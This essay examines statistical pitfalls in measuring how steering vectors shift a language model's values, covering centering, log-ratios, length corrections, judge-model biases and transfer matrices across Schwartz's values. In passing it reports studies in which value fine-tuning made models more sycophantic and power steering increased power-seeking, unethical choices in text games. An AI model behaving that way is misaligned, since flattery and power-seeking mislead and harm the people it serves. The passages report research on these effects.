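The covariances between the centered scores and any outside measure must therefore sum to zero, so a value with a weaker than average link to that measure will have a negative covariance. This probably explains why, in Borg and Bardi's survey data, tradition's correlation with feeling positive about oneself was .04 before centering and −.12 after. The negative correlation means that tradition was less strongly linked to feeling positive about oneself than other values were. It doesn't show that traditional people think less of themselves, although response style may also have inflated the raw correlation.

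Ipsative scores can lose a lot of predictive power when the average matters. Clemans used six ability tests to predict the grades of 129 students at the University of Washington. The best combination of raw scores correlated with grades at .59, but the correlation fell to .47 after he made the scores ipsative. The raw social studies score alone correlated at .53. General ability helps students get good grades, and making the scores ipsative removed that information. Centered value scores would lose predictive power in the same way if elevation turned out to predict what a model does.

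A regression on all ten centered scores also cannot show which value matters most. It has no unique solution unless the researcher leaves one value out, and the predictions are equally good whichever value is left out. Clemans gives the example of using the *Study of Values* to select trainees for the ministry. Dropping the religious score would not make the predictions worse, because the other five scores determine it.

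### Falls that centering creates

If steering raises tradition by 2 points and changes none of the other nine values, centering lowers each of those nine scores by 0.2. A chart of the centered scores would show stimulation, hedonism and self-direction falling, as the theory predicts, even though their raw scores had not changed.

Equal falls are a warning sign, because conformity and security also drop by 0.2 in this example, when they should rise according to the theory. Unequal changes are better evidence of a structured shift, but they still don't show that anything fell. The three invented results below have the same centered scores.

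| Raw result | Tradition | Three neighbours | Other six values | Elevation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value falls | +2.0 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Six values fall | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| All values rise | +2.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| **Centered change in every case** | **+1.5** | **+0.5** | **−0.5** | **0** |

In all three cases, tradition gains 2 points relative to stimulation, one of the other six values. Centering subtracts the same number from both scores, so it doesn't change the gap between them. The centered scores can therefore support a claim that the model now ranks tradition higher relative to stimulation. But steering suppressed stimulation only in the second case, and only the raw scores can identify that case. Likewise, a lower centered score for benevolence doesn't show whether steering a model toward achievement has made it care less about the people it advises.

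Making scores sum to a constant can create large differences between people on an attribute where they had none. Clemans invented scores for ten people on four attributes and gave everyone the same score on the fourth. After he made the scores ipsative, the fourth attribute varied more than any of the others, because people with higher original totals now had lower scores on it.

Comparisons between respondents have the same limit. *Ipsative measurement and the analysis of organizational values* (van Eijnatten, van der Ark and Holloway, 2014) gives a hypothetical example of two organisations that employees rate on four kinds of culture. The first gets 60 points for teamwork out of a total of 300, and the second gets 25 out of 50. As shares, their teamwork scores are 20 and 50 per cent, so the second organisation seems to have more teamwork although its raw score is less than half as high.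 Similarly, if one steered model has a higher centered score for tradition than another, it rates tradition higher relative to its other values, but it could still endorse tradition less than the other model does.

### Additive and proportional rises

Centering removes a general rise only if every score goes up by the same amount. Counts of value mentions may instead grow in proportion to the length of the text, and then shares of the total count work better.

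Geologists have the same problem with the composition of rocks, and the statistician John Aitchison developed a method for it based on ratios. Tang, Nordhausen and colleagues (2026), in *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data*, describe one version, the centered log-ratio:

centered log-ratio = ln(count / geometric mean of all the counts)

The geometric mean of k counts is the kth root of their product. The formula is equivalent to taking the logarithm of every count and then subtracting the mean of the logarithms. The results sum to zero, so they are ipsative too, and their covariance matrix is singular.

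The table compares the three methods on invented counts for tradition, security, benevolence and universalism, in that order.

| Change | Counts | Centered counts | Shares (%) | Centered log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6, 6 | −2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 11, 22, 33, 33 | −0.72, −0.03, 0.38, 0.38 |
| All double | 4, 8, 12, 12 | −5, −1, 3, 3 | 11, 22, 33, 33 | −0.72, −0.03, 0.38, 0.38 |
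| Each rises by 1 | 3, 5, 7, 7 | −2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 14, 23, 32, 32 | −0.55, −0.04, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Only tradition rises, by 4 | 6, 4, 6, 6 | 0.5, −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 27, 18, 27, 27 | 0.10, −0.30, 0.10, 0.10 |

When the counts double, centering widens the gaps between values and makes tradition appear to decline, while the shares and log-ratios correctly stay the same. When each count rises by 1, perhaps because the model now ends with a sentence that names every value, centering correctly leaves the scores unchanged. But tradition's share falsely suggests a gain, because one extra mention is a larger proportional increase for a rare value than for a common one.

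The bottom row shows another problem with shares, which is that common values lose the most when another value rises. Only tradition's count rises, but security's share falls by 4 percentage points and the shares of benevolence and universalism fall by 6 each. Abbo and Belpaeme's detector found universalism more often than any other value in baseline replies, and universalism lies opposite power on Schwartz's circle. If steering raised only power, universalism's share would therefore fall by more percentage points than any other value's, which would look like the trade-off that Schwartz's theory predicts. Centered counts and centered log-ratios spread the artificial fall equally over the off-target values.

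Researchers can tell a proportional rise from an additive one by comparing each value's change with its starting score. A proportional rise is larger for values that start higher, while an additive rise is about the same for every value. In Abbo and Belpaeme's published counts, the correlation between the number of original dialogues that showed a value and the increase after a baseline reply is −.01. This is a poor fit for a proportional rise, so centering is the better choice for those counts, although the increases vary too much for the rise to be purely additive. The low correlation may partly reflect the counting method, because each text can count only once for a value, which left common values less room to grow.

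Shares and log-ratios are unsuitable for questionnaire ratings, which have no true zero. If a model rates tradition 2 and benevolence 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, the ratio is 2. Numbering the same scale from 0 to 5 changes the ratio to 3, but the difference is still 2 points.

### Zero counts

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so log-ratios cannot be calculated when a value has no mentions. *The chiPower transformation* (2022) notes that zeros have been called the "Achilles heel" of this kind of analysis. Researchers usually replace zeros with a small positive number. Van Eijnatten and colleagues, whose respondents divided 100 points among four kinds of culture, used 0.5, halfway between zero and the smallest positive whole number.

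The number that replaces a zero can determine the result. Suppose steering raises mentions of tradition from 0 to 2 while mentions of security stay at 4. The log-ratio of tradition to security rises by 1.39 if the zero is replaced with 0.5, and by 3.00 if it is replaced with 0.1. *GeoCoDA* (2023), a guide to analysing geochemical data, warns that different replacements can lead to different results.

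The reason a count is zero also matters. *Testing for a common subspace in compositional datasets with structural zeros* (2025) distinguishes structural zeros, where the thing counted is absent, from counting zeros, where the sample missed it by chance. A reply about how to boil an egg has a structural zero for power because power is irrelevant to the question, and replacing that zero with 0.5 would record a value the reply doesn't express. A short reply about a career change that could have mentioned power but happened not to has a counting zero.

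Counts from single replies will include many zeros of both kinds. Researchers can avoid most of them by adding up the mentions across all replies under one steering condition before taking logarithms. Pooling also helps with small counts, which are unreliable even when they aren't zero. A rise from 1 mention to 2 changes the logarithm as much as a rise from 100 to 200, but the first could easily be due to chance.

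### When ipsative scores work well

Defenders of ipsative scores argue that they suit values because people hold values in an order of priority, and because nearly all values are socially desirable, so rating each one separately may not distinguish between them. In *A Lognormal Ipsative Model for Multidimensional Compositional Items*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a test of Schwartz's values in which 512 people divided a fixed number of points among statements. They scored the answers as log-ratios and got reliabilities above .85. Their model is meant for comparing values within one person, and they recommend a different kind of model for ranking people.

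Clemans listed problems with ipsative scores but also cautioned against assuming that raw scores are better. He cited a comparison by Talbott in which a forced-choice personality test predicted eight of ten outcomes better than rating scales for the same traits. Perfect raw scores would always predict at least as well as ipsative scores derived from them, but real ratings contain response styles, and removing those can improve prediction more than the lost information harms it. The two instruments also used different questions, so the result can't be attributed to the scoring alone.

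Another defence is that the distortions shrink as the number of scales grows. With 30 scales the average correlation is only −.03, and Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite studies of well-designed tests of that size in which ipsative and ordinary scores put people in much the same order. The scales also need to be fairly independent. If all pairs of raw scores correlate at r, Clemans's formula for the correlation between a raw score and its ipsative version is

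√((k − 1)(1 − r) / k)

For ten unrelated values with equal variances, a value's raw and ipsative scores correlate at .95. If the values correlate with each other at .3, that figure falls to .79, and increasing their number to 30 raises it only to .82. But if the values correlate at .3 only because of acquiescence, the ipsative scores are better than the raw ones.

Scores also need comparable units before researchers center them, because no later adjustment can undo the effect of unequal units. Questionnaire ratings share one scale, but a value detector's tradition scores might range from 0 to 1 while nearly all its universalism scores fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Tradition would then dominate the average that centering subtracts from each score. When Clemans doubled the spread of one of three attributes and halved the spread of another, the ipsative scores for the attribute with the halved spread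 correlated at −.57 with those he had calculated from equal spreads.

Adding or dropping a value changes the average and therefore every centered score. It doesn't change the gap between the scores for tradition and stimulation, or their log-ratio, so either is a safer basis for comparing a study of 10 values with a study of 19.

In 1970, the psychologist L. E. Hicks, whom van Eijnatten and colleagues quote, argued for using ipsative scores only where researchers had shown that response bias exists, that it makes the scores less valid, and that an ipsative format improves validity more than other corrections do. Meyer and colleagues' results go a long way toward showing that response bias exists in language models. To check the other two conditions, researchers would need to test whether centered gains predict a steered model's choices between values better than raw gains do, and better than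 gains corrected with reversed items.

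## Value-laden language in free text

A questionnaire has the same number of items in every condition, but in free text a steered model can write twice as much as before or sound more earnest. Either change can raise the scores for several values at once, even if the model's priorities stay the same. How much they rise depends on what the scorer counts.

### Five kinds of score

Suppose a user asks whether to skip a family ceremony for a once-in-a-lifetime trip. The original reply has five sentences, one of which mildly supports going to the ceremony out of respect for custom. The table shows how changing one feature of the reply at a time affects five kinds of tradition score, assuming the scorer makes no mistakes.

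| Reply | Presence | Count | Rate per sentence | Signed stance | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | +1 | +1 |
| Twice as long, same mix | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | +1 | +1 |
| Three of the five sentences support tradition | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | +1 | +1 |
| The one sentence firmly puts tradition first | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | +1 | +2 |
| The one sentence mildly rejects tradition | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |

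Presence records whether the value comes up, and count records how many sentences mention it. Signed stance scores each mention +1 if it is in favour and −1 if it is against, then averages the scores. Intensity also grades how strong the stance is, here from −2 to +2. Rate and intensity together detect every change except the extra length, which a researcher would usually want to ignore.

Presence seems unaffected by length in the table, but only because the original reply already mentions tradition. If each sentence has a chance q of expressing a value, independently of the others, a reply of n sentences expresses it with probability

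1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a value with q = 0.1, this probability rises from 41 to 65 per cent when the reply grows from five sentences to ten. The same change adds only 9 points for a rare value with q = 0.02 and 7 points for a common one with q = 0.4. Longer replies raise presence scores most for values of moderate frequency, so subtracting the average over all values would still leave those values with falsely raised scores. This applies to any detector that records only presence, including Abbo and Belpaeme's.

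A rate per sentence avoids the problem but creates a smaller one. If a steered model adds three sentences about train times, the rate for every value falls, even though the response still contains the same value-laden language.

### Vocabulary, stance and tone

Han and colleagues publish two answers that each contain the word "achievements" once. One tells a user how to get a higher salary and recommends quantifying achievements before a performance review. The other responds to a user who wants to stop measuring their self-worth by productivity, and says that output and achievements don't define their value. The judge model classed only the first answer as expressing achievement. A scorer that counted the word would give both the same score.

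Word lists also ignore whose value a text describes. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a schoolchild's diary scored with the Personal Values Dictionary, which lists words that psychologists associate with each of Schwartz's values. The dictionary counts the word "money" toward power, although the child had handed the money to a police officer. It also counts "goal" toward self-direction, although it was the child's desk mate who had the goal of becoming a pilot.

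Errors like these affect a target gain only if steering changes how often they occur. It probably does, because a model steered toward any value is likely to use more moral vocabulary, including words such as "respect" and "community" that could count toward several values.

A judge model can recognise stance, and Han and colleagues explicitly prompt theirs to do so. They instruct the judge, GPT-4o-mini, to look at intent, actions and attitudes, and to choose one of five labels from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns". It agreed with human annotators 91.5 per cent of the time, ranging from 85 per cent for self-direction to 98 per cent for universalism.

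High agreement on each value doesn't rule out a general rise in scores, because the remaining errors may be correlated across values. A judge that scores a warm reply too high on benevolence may also score it too high on tradition and security. Psychologists call this a halo effect, where one favourable impression influences all the ratings. The risk is greater if the judge rates every value in one response, since its earlier ratings are then part of the input for the later ones.

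Researchers can test for that by shuffling the order of the values and by asking for each rating in a separate prompt. Separate prompts won't help if the cause is the reply's tone, because the judge sees the same warm reply every time. To test for an effect of tone, researchers could rewrite a sample of unsteered replies in a warmer tone without changing the advice, and see which scores go up.

Some evidence suggests that a change of tone accompanies many different values. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned models toward 15 values and found that training on each one increased human-like language and made the models more validating and sycophantic. Training on one value also brought out related values and sometimes contrasting ones. The rise in contrasting values is what we would expect if training increased the expression of values in general. Steering may behave differently, because fine-tuning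 changes a model permanently.

### Vectors extracted with and without a value prompt

Han and colleagues' experiments let us compare the gains that the same vectors produce on questionnaires and in free text. They extracted two vectors for each value from a model's responses to a pool of 26,334 user queries, one from responses given with an empty system prompt and one from responses given with a system prompt instructing the model to prioritise the value.

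They also tested what was left of each vector after removing its overlap with the other. The table gives the gains averaged over the ten values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in English. In the free-text version, the model answered the 40-item questionnaire in its own words, and GPT-4o scored the answers.

| Vector | Questionnaire (1 to 6) | Free text (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.86 | +1.03 |
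| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.31 | +0.52 |

The gains in free text are much smaller than those on the questionnaire. The unprompted vector moved the questionnaire score by 37 per cent of its range and the free-text score by 10 per cent of its range. For the prompted vector, the figures were 49 and 11 per cent. The comparison is rough because the model rates itself on the questionnaire, while GPT-4o rates the free text. Still, it seems easier to make a model choose "very much like me" than to make it write text that a judge rates as more committed to the value.

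The advantage of the prompted vectors is also much smaller in free text. Their gain is 31 per cent larger than that of the unprompted vectors on the questionnaire, but only 9 per cent larger in free text. With the overlap removed, the prompted vectors keep more than half of their questionnaire gain and the unprompted ones keep almost none, yet the two do about equally well in free text. This pattern also holds on average across the five languages Han and colleagues tested.

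A greater readiness to accept whatever an item describes would explain this, because it would raise questionnaire scores a lot and free-text scores less. Han and colleagues found a compliance direction in the differences between prompted and unprompted vectors, which fits this explanation. The direction accounts for 48 to 68 per cent of the variance among those differences, so much of what a value prompt adds is the same whichever value it names. Adding the direction to the activations also made models better at following instructions about gender in translations, a task unrelated to Schwartz's values.

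The prompted vectors also favour a narrow vocabulary. Han and colleagues multiplied each vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into word probabilities, to find the words that the vector makes more likely. For achievement, the prompted vector favours "success", "excellence" and "goals", while the unprompted one favours words such as "data", "project" and "work". A measure of how evenly each vector spreads probability over the vocabulary averaged 0.141 for prompted vectors and 0.313 for unprompted ones.

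Copying from the prompt explains only a little of this. When Han and colleagues wrote new prompts that described behaviour, such as seeking out difficult tasks and enjoying accomplishments that impress others, without naming the value, the measure rose only to 0.159.

A keyword-based scorer will therefore overrate prompted steering relative to unprompted steering. It may also show relationships between values that exist only in the vocabulary. The prompted vectors for power and achievement both promote "leadership", "strategic", "leverage" and "ambitious", so steering toward power would also raise the keyword score for achievement, its neighbour on Schwartz's circle. Schwartz's theory predicts the same rise when there is a real shift in values.

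Unprompted vectors have a different weakness. They can pick up the topic of a conversation along with the value. After the overlap with the prompted vector is removed, the words that the unprompted tradition vector promotes most include "famous", "tourist", "romantic" and "picturesque", probably because many of the responses that expressed tradition were about places to visit. A judge might see more tradition in a reply that has only shifted toward sightseeing.

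The text and tables in Han and colleagues' appendices on steering report each vector's effect on its own value, or the average of those effects. They don't include scores for the off-target values, which would show how much of the gains was general.

The nearest substitute is a test on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that measures power-seeking and unethical choices. Steering the model toward power increased both, while steering it toward benevolence decreased both. If the two vectors only made the model more value-laden, they would not have opposite effects on the same choices. This is good evidence that the vectors carry some value-specific content, though only for two of the ten values.

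Han and colleagues examine why some values gain more than others. Across several models, the gain correlated with the unsteered score at −0.66 for unprompted vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones, which they attribute to a ceiling effect. That is plausible, but the gain is calculated by subtracting the unsteered score, so random error in that score would produce a negative correlation by itself. A general push toward the top of the scale would also produce one.

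### Graded targets and anchor texts

Most steering experiments only try to make a model express more of a value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for replies at four levels: +2 (strongly values), +1 (slightly values), −1 (slightly rejects) and −2 (strongly rejects). They then checked whether the replies matched the requested level.

Direct ratings by a judge were too unstable for scoring values in free text. Kim and colleagues had several language models rate 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values on a scale from −10 to 10, and compared these ratings with scores based on ranking.

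| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the highest and lowest score for one text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign-flip rate (models disagree on whether a text is for or against the value) | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the direction | 82.5% | 86.8% |

To build the ranking scale, models compare texts, mostly in pairs, and say which supports the value more. Each text i has an unknown strength θᵢ, and the chance that it wins against text j is

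P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Kim and colleagues find the strengths that best fit all the comparisons and convert them to the scale from −10 to 10. A judge scores a new reply by ranking it alongside five of these anchor texts, chosen to cover the whole scale. It does this three times with different anchors, and the reply's positions in the three rankings determine its score.

An unstable judge affects a target gain less than readers might infer from the table, because a consistent bias cancels in the subtraction. Ranking helps mainly when researchers compare results across judges or prompts.

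Ranking replies against anchors doesn't remove a general rise in scores. If a steered model becomes more earnest about everything, its replies will outrank more of the anchors for every value. Many anchors are also very short, such as "Stealing bread to save a starving child", so a long reply may rank above them partly because it has more room for argument. Kim and colleagues also fit a separate scale for each value, so a score of 5 for tradition may not be as strong as a score of 5 for stimulation, and centering the scores would mean averaging across ten different units.

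The negative targets are more useful for detecting a general rise, because they work somewhat like reversed items. A prompt to reject tradition should produce about as much value-laden language as a prompt to embrace it, but with the opposite effect on priorities. For an off-target value, a researcher could therefore calculate

general part = (change at +2 + change at −2) / 2

specific part = (change at +2 − change at −2) / 2

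Suppose stimulation rises by 1 point when the model embraces tradition and by 2 points when it rejects tradition. The general part is 1.5 and the specific part is −0.5. The specific part is negative because embracing tradition lowers stimulation relative to the general rise, as Schwartz's theory predicts. A researcher who looked only at the condition where the model embraces tradition would wrongly conclude that the two values support each other.

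The calculation assumes that the two prompts have equally strong effects, but Kim and colleagues found that they often don't. Hedonism rose readily but was hard to lower. Security started so high that it mostly moved down, and conformity hardly moved in either direction. The calculation is therefore safer to use for off-target values that start near the middle of the scale.

When Kim and colleagues steered several values at once, they found signs of trade-offs. In one experiment, the prompt gave five values the targets +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2. The value with the +2 target dominated the results, and a value in mild tension with it could fall even if its own target was positive. Conformity, for example, fell when universalism had the +2 target. In another experiment, they tried to lower two opposed values together. Often one dropped sharply while the other barely moved or rose slightly. A general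 change in language would have moved both in the same direction.

### Does scoring free text remove response bias?

Ye and colleagues say that their method, generative psychometrics for values, reduces the response bias found in questionnaires. A language model first splits a text into "perceptions", which are short statements that each express a view, such as a wish to do well in the next exam. A second model, fine-tuned for the task, then estimates whether each perception is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it. If the value is relevant and the stance is clear, the score is

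score = probability of support − probability of opposition

Otherwise the perception has no score for that value. The text's final score for a value is the average over the perceptions that have a score for it.

This removes acquiescence by the model under test, because it has no statement to agree with. A general rise may take other forms, and the averaging removes only some of them. In the invented example below, supporting perceptions score +0.9 and opposing ones −0.9, and the counts are the same for each of ten values.

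| Reply | Supporting perceptions per value | Opposing perceptions per value | Score for every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Twice as much value-laden language | 4 | 2 | +0.3 |
| No more criticism of any value | 3 | 0 | +0.9 |

The method correctly leaves scores unchanged when a reply says twice as much about everything, which would double a simple count. But if steering makes the model more positive about all the values, every score rises by 0.6, and the target value appears to have gained. Averaging also hides some real changes. If a model went from one supporting remark about tradition to twenty, while still mentioning everything else once, its tradition score would not change.

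Ye and colleagues measured the values of 17 language models in three ways and calculated how the values correlated across models. With questionnaires, nearly all the correlations were positive, even between values that should conflict, which suggests that some models score higher on everything. With the new method, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle correlated positively and distant ones negatively.

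In the third method, ValueBench, models answer questionnaire items in free text and a judge scores the answers. Its correlations were also nearly all positive, so using free text does not by itself prevent a general rise. Han and colleagues' free-text gains may reflect such a rise, because their test follows the same procedure.

The better pattern from generative psychometrics could come partly from the scorer. Ye and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuned model has learned how values relate to one another, which makes its scores coherent. If it tends to score support for stimulation as opposition to tradition, the two values will correlate negatively regardless of what the tested models wrote. To test for this, researchers could score texts written so that support for the two values varies independently. Any negative correlation would then come from the scorer.

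Agreement with other measures is also weak. On 791 blogs, the method's scores for Schwartz's four higher-order groups correlated with those from the Personal Values Dictionary at only .04 to .09. The dictionary makes many mistakes, so the weak correlations don't show which of the two is wrong, but they give the new method little support.

The claim about response bias also concerns differences between models, not changes caused by steering. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim, applies the method to 33 models, each with 21 prompts that assign the model a value, and uses the scores to look for groups of related values. Comparing such scores with those from the same models without the assigned values could show directly whether naming one value raises the average over all of them.

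### Correcting for length and style

Rankings of chatbots have a similar problem, because people often prefer longer and more elaborately formatted answers. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, introduced a statistical correction in 2024. It models each vote as

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here βA and βB are the strengths of the two chatbots, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. Each z is a difference in style between the two answers. One is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and others cover headings, lists and bold text. The coefficients γ measure how much each difference sways voters. The estimated strengths then describe how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same length and format.

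For value scores, a researcher can fit a similar model to steered and unsteered replies to the same questions, separately for each value:

score = question effect + steering effect + c × log₂(length) + d × style + error

The steering effect is 0 for unsteered replies, and the logarithm makes c the change in the score each time the length doubles. For scores that record only whether a value is present, the same terms would go inside σ. Suppose steering toward tradition doubles the length of the replies, and c is 0.6 for both tradition and stimulation. If the raw gains are 1.5 for tradition and 0.6 for stimulation, the corrected gains are 0.9 and 0. Extra length accounts for all of the rise in stimulation but only 0.6 of the rise in tradition.

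The coefficient c is hard to estimate if all the steered replies are longer than all the unsteered ones, because any difference between them could then be due to either length or steering. It is better to ask the unsteered model for short, medium and long replies and estimate c from those. Each value needs its own coefficient, because extra length affects common and rare values differently.

A single coefficient may still be too simple. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) found that five models' value preferences in short answers correlated only weakly with those in long answers. Preferences also correlated weakly between different kinds of long answer. If longer answers change the order of a model's values, subtracting a fixed amount per doubling of length won't recover the order in its short answers.

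A more serious danger is that the correction removes a real effect. Steering may work partly through wording, so that

raw gain = gain at equal length and style + gain through length + gain through style

In the example, the correction attributes 0.6 points of the gain in the tradition score to length. Removing those points is right if the extra sentences are padding or praise every value in turn. But the extra sentences may explain why the ceremony matters to the user's grandparents. In that case, the reply is longer because the model gives more weight to tradition, and the correction subtracts part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

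The choice of style features matters for the same reason. Controlling for headings and bullet points is fairly safe because they have no obvious connection with tradition. But words such as "heritage" and "custom" are part of how a text expresses tradition, so controlling for them would remove most of the gain, whatever its cause. The risk of controlling for an earnest tone is somewhere between the two.

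Off-target scores help researchers decide how to treat the gain through length. If stimulation and hedonism rise by about as much as their own length coefficients predict, the extra text is probably general. If they stay level while the replies double in length, the extra text is mostly about tradition, and the uncorrected gain is more accurate. Researchers should publish both the corrected and uncorrected gains, along with the average reply length in each condition.

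Researchers could also ask for replies of a fixed length in both conditions, which removes the need for the regression but may change what the model says. Or they could score only the final recommendation. If the model now advises the user to attend the ceremony when it previously advised taking the trip, the change goes beyond wording, however long the explanation is.

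## Scoring every value when one is steered

Off-target scores can show how much of a gain comes from longer replies, and they can do the same for any other cause of a general rise. A complete set of them fills the transfer matrix, with steered values in rows and scored values in columns. Each entry is a change from the unsteered model:

transfer(i, j) = score for value j when steering toward value i − unsteered score for value j

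The target gains lie on the diagonal. Schwartz's circle predicts that each row will form a wave, with rises around the target and falls opposite it, whereas a general rise lifts the whole row. A real row can combine the two, and some values may also rise easily whichever value the steering aims at:

transfer(i, j) = overall average + row effect + column effect + specific effect

The overall average plus the row effect is the mean of row i, which is the general rise. The column effect is large for values that rise easily. The specific effect is what remains for one pair of values. It should be positive for neighbours and negative for opposites.

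### Twenty values and seven methods

Abootorabi and colleagues filled a 20 × 20 matrix for each of seven steering methods on two models without instruction training, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B. Their dataset has 26,428 items, each with a question, a value, an answer that fits the value and a comparison answer. All but 911 items come from Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of arguments that crowdworkers labelled with values. For each value, the researchers drew 200 items and set aside 10 per cent for testing.

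Four of the methods use the differences between the model's activations for the two answers. The other three optimise on outputs, searching for any vector that makes the model prefer the fitting answer. In the table, the target gain is the percentage-point rise in how often the model chooses the fitting answer. The circle correlation measures how well the similarities between the 20 vectors match the values' closeness on the circle.

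| Method | How it steers | Target gain, Qwen | Circle correlation, Qwen | Target gain, Llama | Circle correlation, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Adds the average activation difference | 11.7 | 0.46 | 17.6 | 0.50 |
| SAS | Does the same with sparse features | 10.0 | 0.51 | 19.9 | 0.42 |
| ODESteer | Moves activations in small steps toward those of fitting answers | 9.7 | 0.27 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
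| SphericalSteer | Rotates activations toward the average difference | 9.4 | 0.40 | 17.6 | 0.49 |
| OPT | Trains a vector to make fitting answers more likely | 9.6 | 0.11 | 6.0 | −0.05 |
| BiPO | Trains one vector to work in both directions | 8.9 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 0.11 |
| COLD-Steer | Estimates the effect of one training step | 5.5 | 0.03 | 7.5 | −0.04 |

OPT and SphericalSteer have almost the same target gain on Qwen, so a target-only evaluation would rate them about equal. But of the two, only SphericalSteer's vectors partly reproduce the circle. Even the unsteered model's average activations for the 20 values correlate with the circle at 0.22, higher than for any of the three methods optimised on outputs.

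Abootorabi and colleagues describe the two families as comparable at steering the target, which is roughly true on Qwen. On Llama, however, three of the four activation-difference methods gain more than twice as much as any method optimised on outputs, so some of the differences between the families there may come from how strongly they steer.

The correlation of 0.51 has a p-value below 10⁻¹³, but that calculation treats the 190 pairs of values as independent, though they come from only 20 vectors. Shuffling the value labels many times and recomputing the correlation would give a fairer test. The pattern is still fairly robust. It held with a fresh sample of items and with every question and answer reworded, and with CAA the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. The two families also differed in a test that used six moral foundations,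 such as care and loyalty, instead of Schwartz's values.

Part of the pattern may come from overlapping data. The 25,517 items from Touché23-ValueEval come from at most 9,324 arguments, so a typical argument supplies items for two or three values. The vectors for tradition and conformity could be similar because the same arguments went into both. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample in which about half the items had a single label. SAS's correlation on Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and CAA's from 0.46 to 0.32. They point out that the correlation for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, which suggests that the new sample was less orderly in general. But arguments shared between neighbouring values would make unsteered activations look more orderly too, so this doesn't rule out overlap.

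### Subtracting the average vector

Abootorabi and colleagues subtract the average of all 20 vectors from each one before computing the circle correlations, so the correlations describe the corrected vectors. Suppose the tradition vector is (10, 1) and the stimulation vector is (10, −1), where the first number represents value-laden language in general. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so steering toward one is nearly the same as steering toward the other. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

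This correction helps find structure that the shared part would hide. But steering adds the original vector to the model, including the shared part. So even if the vectors for tradition and stimulation point in opposite directions after the correction, steering toward tradition won't necessarily suppress stimulation.

The shared part can be large. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) built vectors for four values in climate debates, including social justice and accuracy. Their main method contrasted the model's activations under a value-specific prompt with those under a neutral one. Before any correction, the similarities between vectors from this and two related methods ranged from 0.70 to 0.85.

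### Subtracting row and column means

Abootorabi and colleagues apply a second correction to the transfer matrix itself. They subtract the mean of each row and each column, which is called two-way centering. The invented matrix below has two opposed values.

| Steered toward | Change in tradition | Change in stimulation | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Stimulation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
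| **Column mean** | **4.5** | **2.5** | **3.5** |

Adding back the overall mean makes the results average zero:

centered entry = entry − row mean − column mean + overall mean

For the effect of tradition steering on stimulation, this gives 2 − 4 − 2.5 + 3.5 = −1. The other entries become 1 for tradition in the top row, and −1 and 1 in the bottom row. Both off-diagonal entries are now negative, although every raw entry is positive. The −1 means that stimulation rose less than expected, given the strength of the tradition vector and how easily stimulation rises. A raw matrix in which the opposed values fell by 1 and the targets rose by 1 would produce the same centered matrix.

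In the bottom row, steering toward stimulation raised both values by 3, so it did not change the model's priorities. But after two-way centering, stimulation has +1 and tradition has −1, which looks like a priority shift. This happens because subtracting the column means compares each steering condition with the average steering condition, not with the unsteered model. To show that steering changed the model's priorities, researchers should subtract only the row mean or compare two values within the same row. Two-way centering tests whether the effect of steering depends on which value they steer toward.

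The centered scores also depend on whether the row and column means include the diagonal, which holds each value's change when that value is targeted. Suppose each of 20 values gains 10 points when targeted and the other values don't change. If the means include the diagonal, two-way centering turns all 380 off-diagonal zeros into −0.5. Abootorabi and colleagues do not specify whether they include it.

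### Do opposed values fall?

Abootorabi and colleagues test the centered matrices against the circle in three ways. The first multiplies each entry by the cosine of the angle between the two values, which is close to 1 for neighbours and −1 for opposites, and averages the results. The second checks whether transfer follows Schwartz's grouping of values into families. The third averages the entries at each distance around the circle and checks whether they decline from neighbours to opposites, where a score of 1 means a perfect decline. On this third measure, the activation-difference methods score 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen, and the methods optimised on outputs score 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the activation-difference methods score 0.43 to 0.99, and the methods optimised on outputs score below zero.

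This is good evidence that activation-difference methods have value-specific effects. If a vector only made the model express values more strongly overall, its effect on each value would not depend on that value's position around the circle. The evidence that the vectors' arrangement makes transfer predictable is weaker. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the circle correlation predicts the cosine measure at 0.84 and the target gain predicts it at 0.78, but 14 cases are too few to show that the circle correlation is the better predictor.

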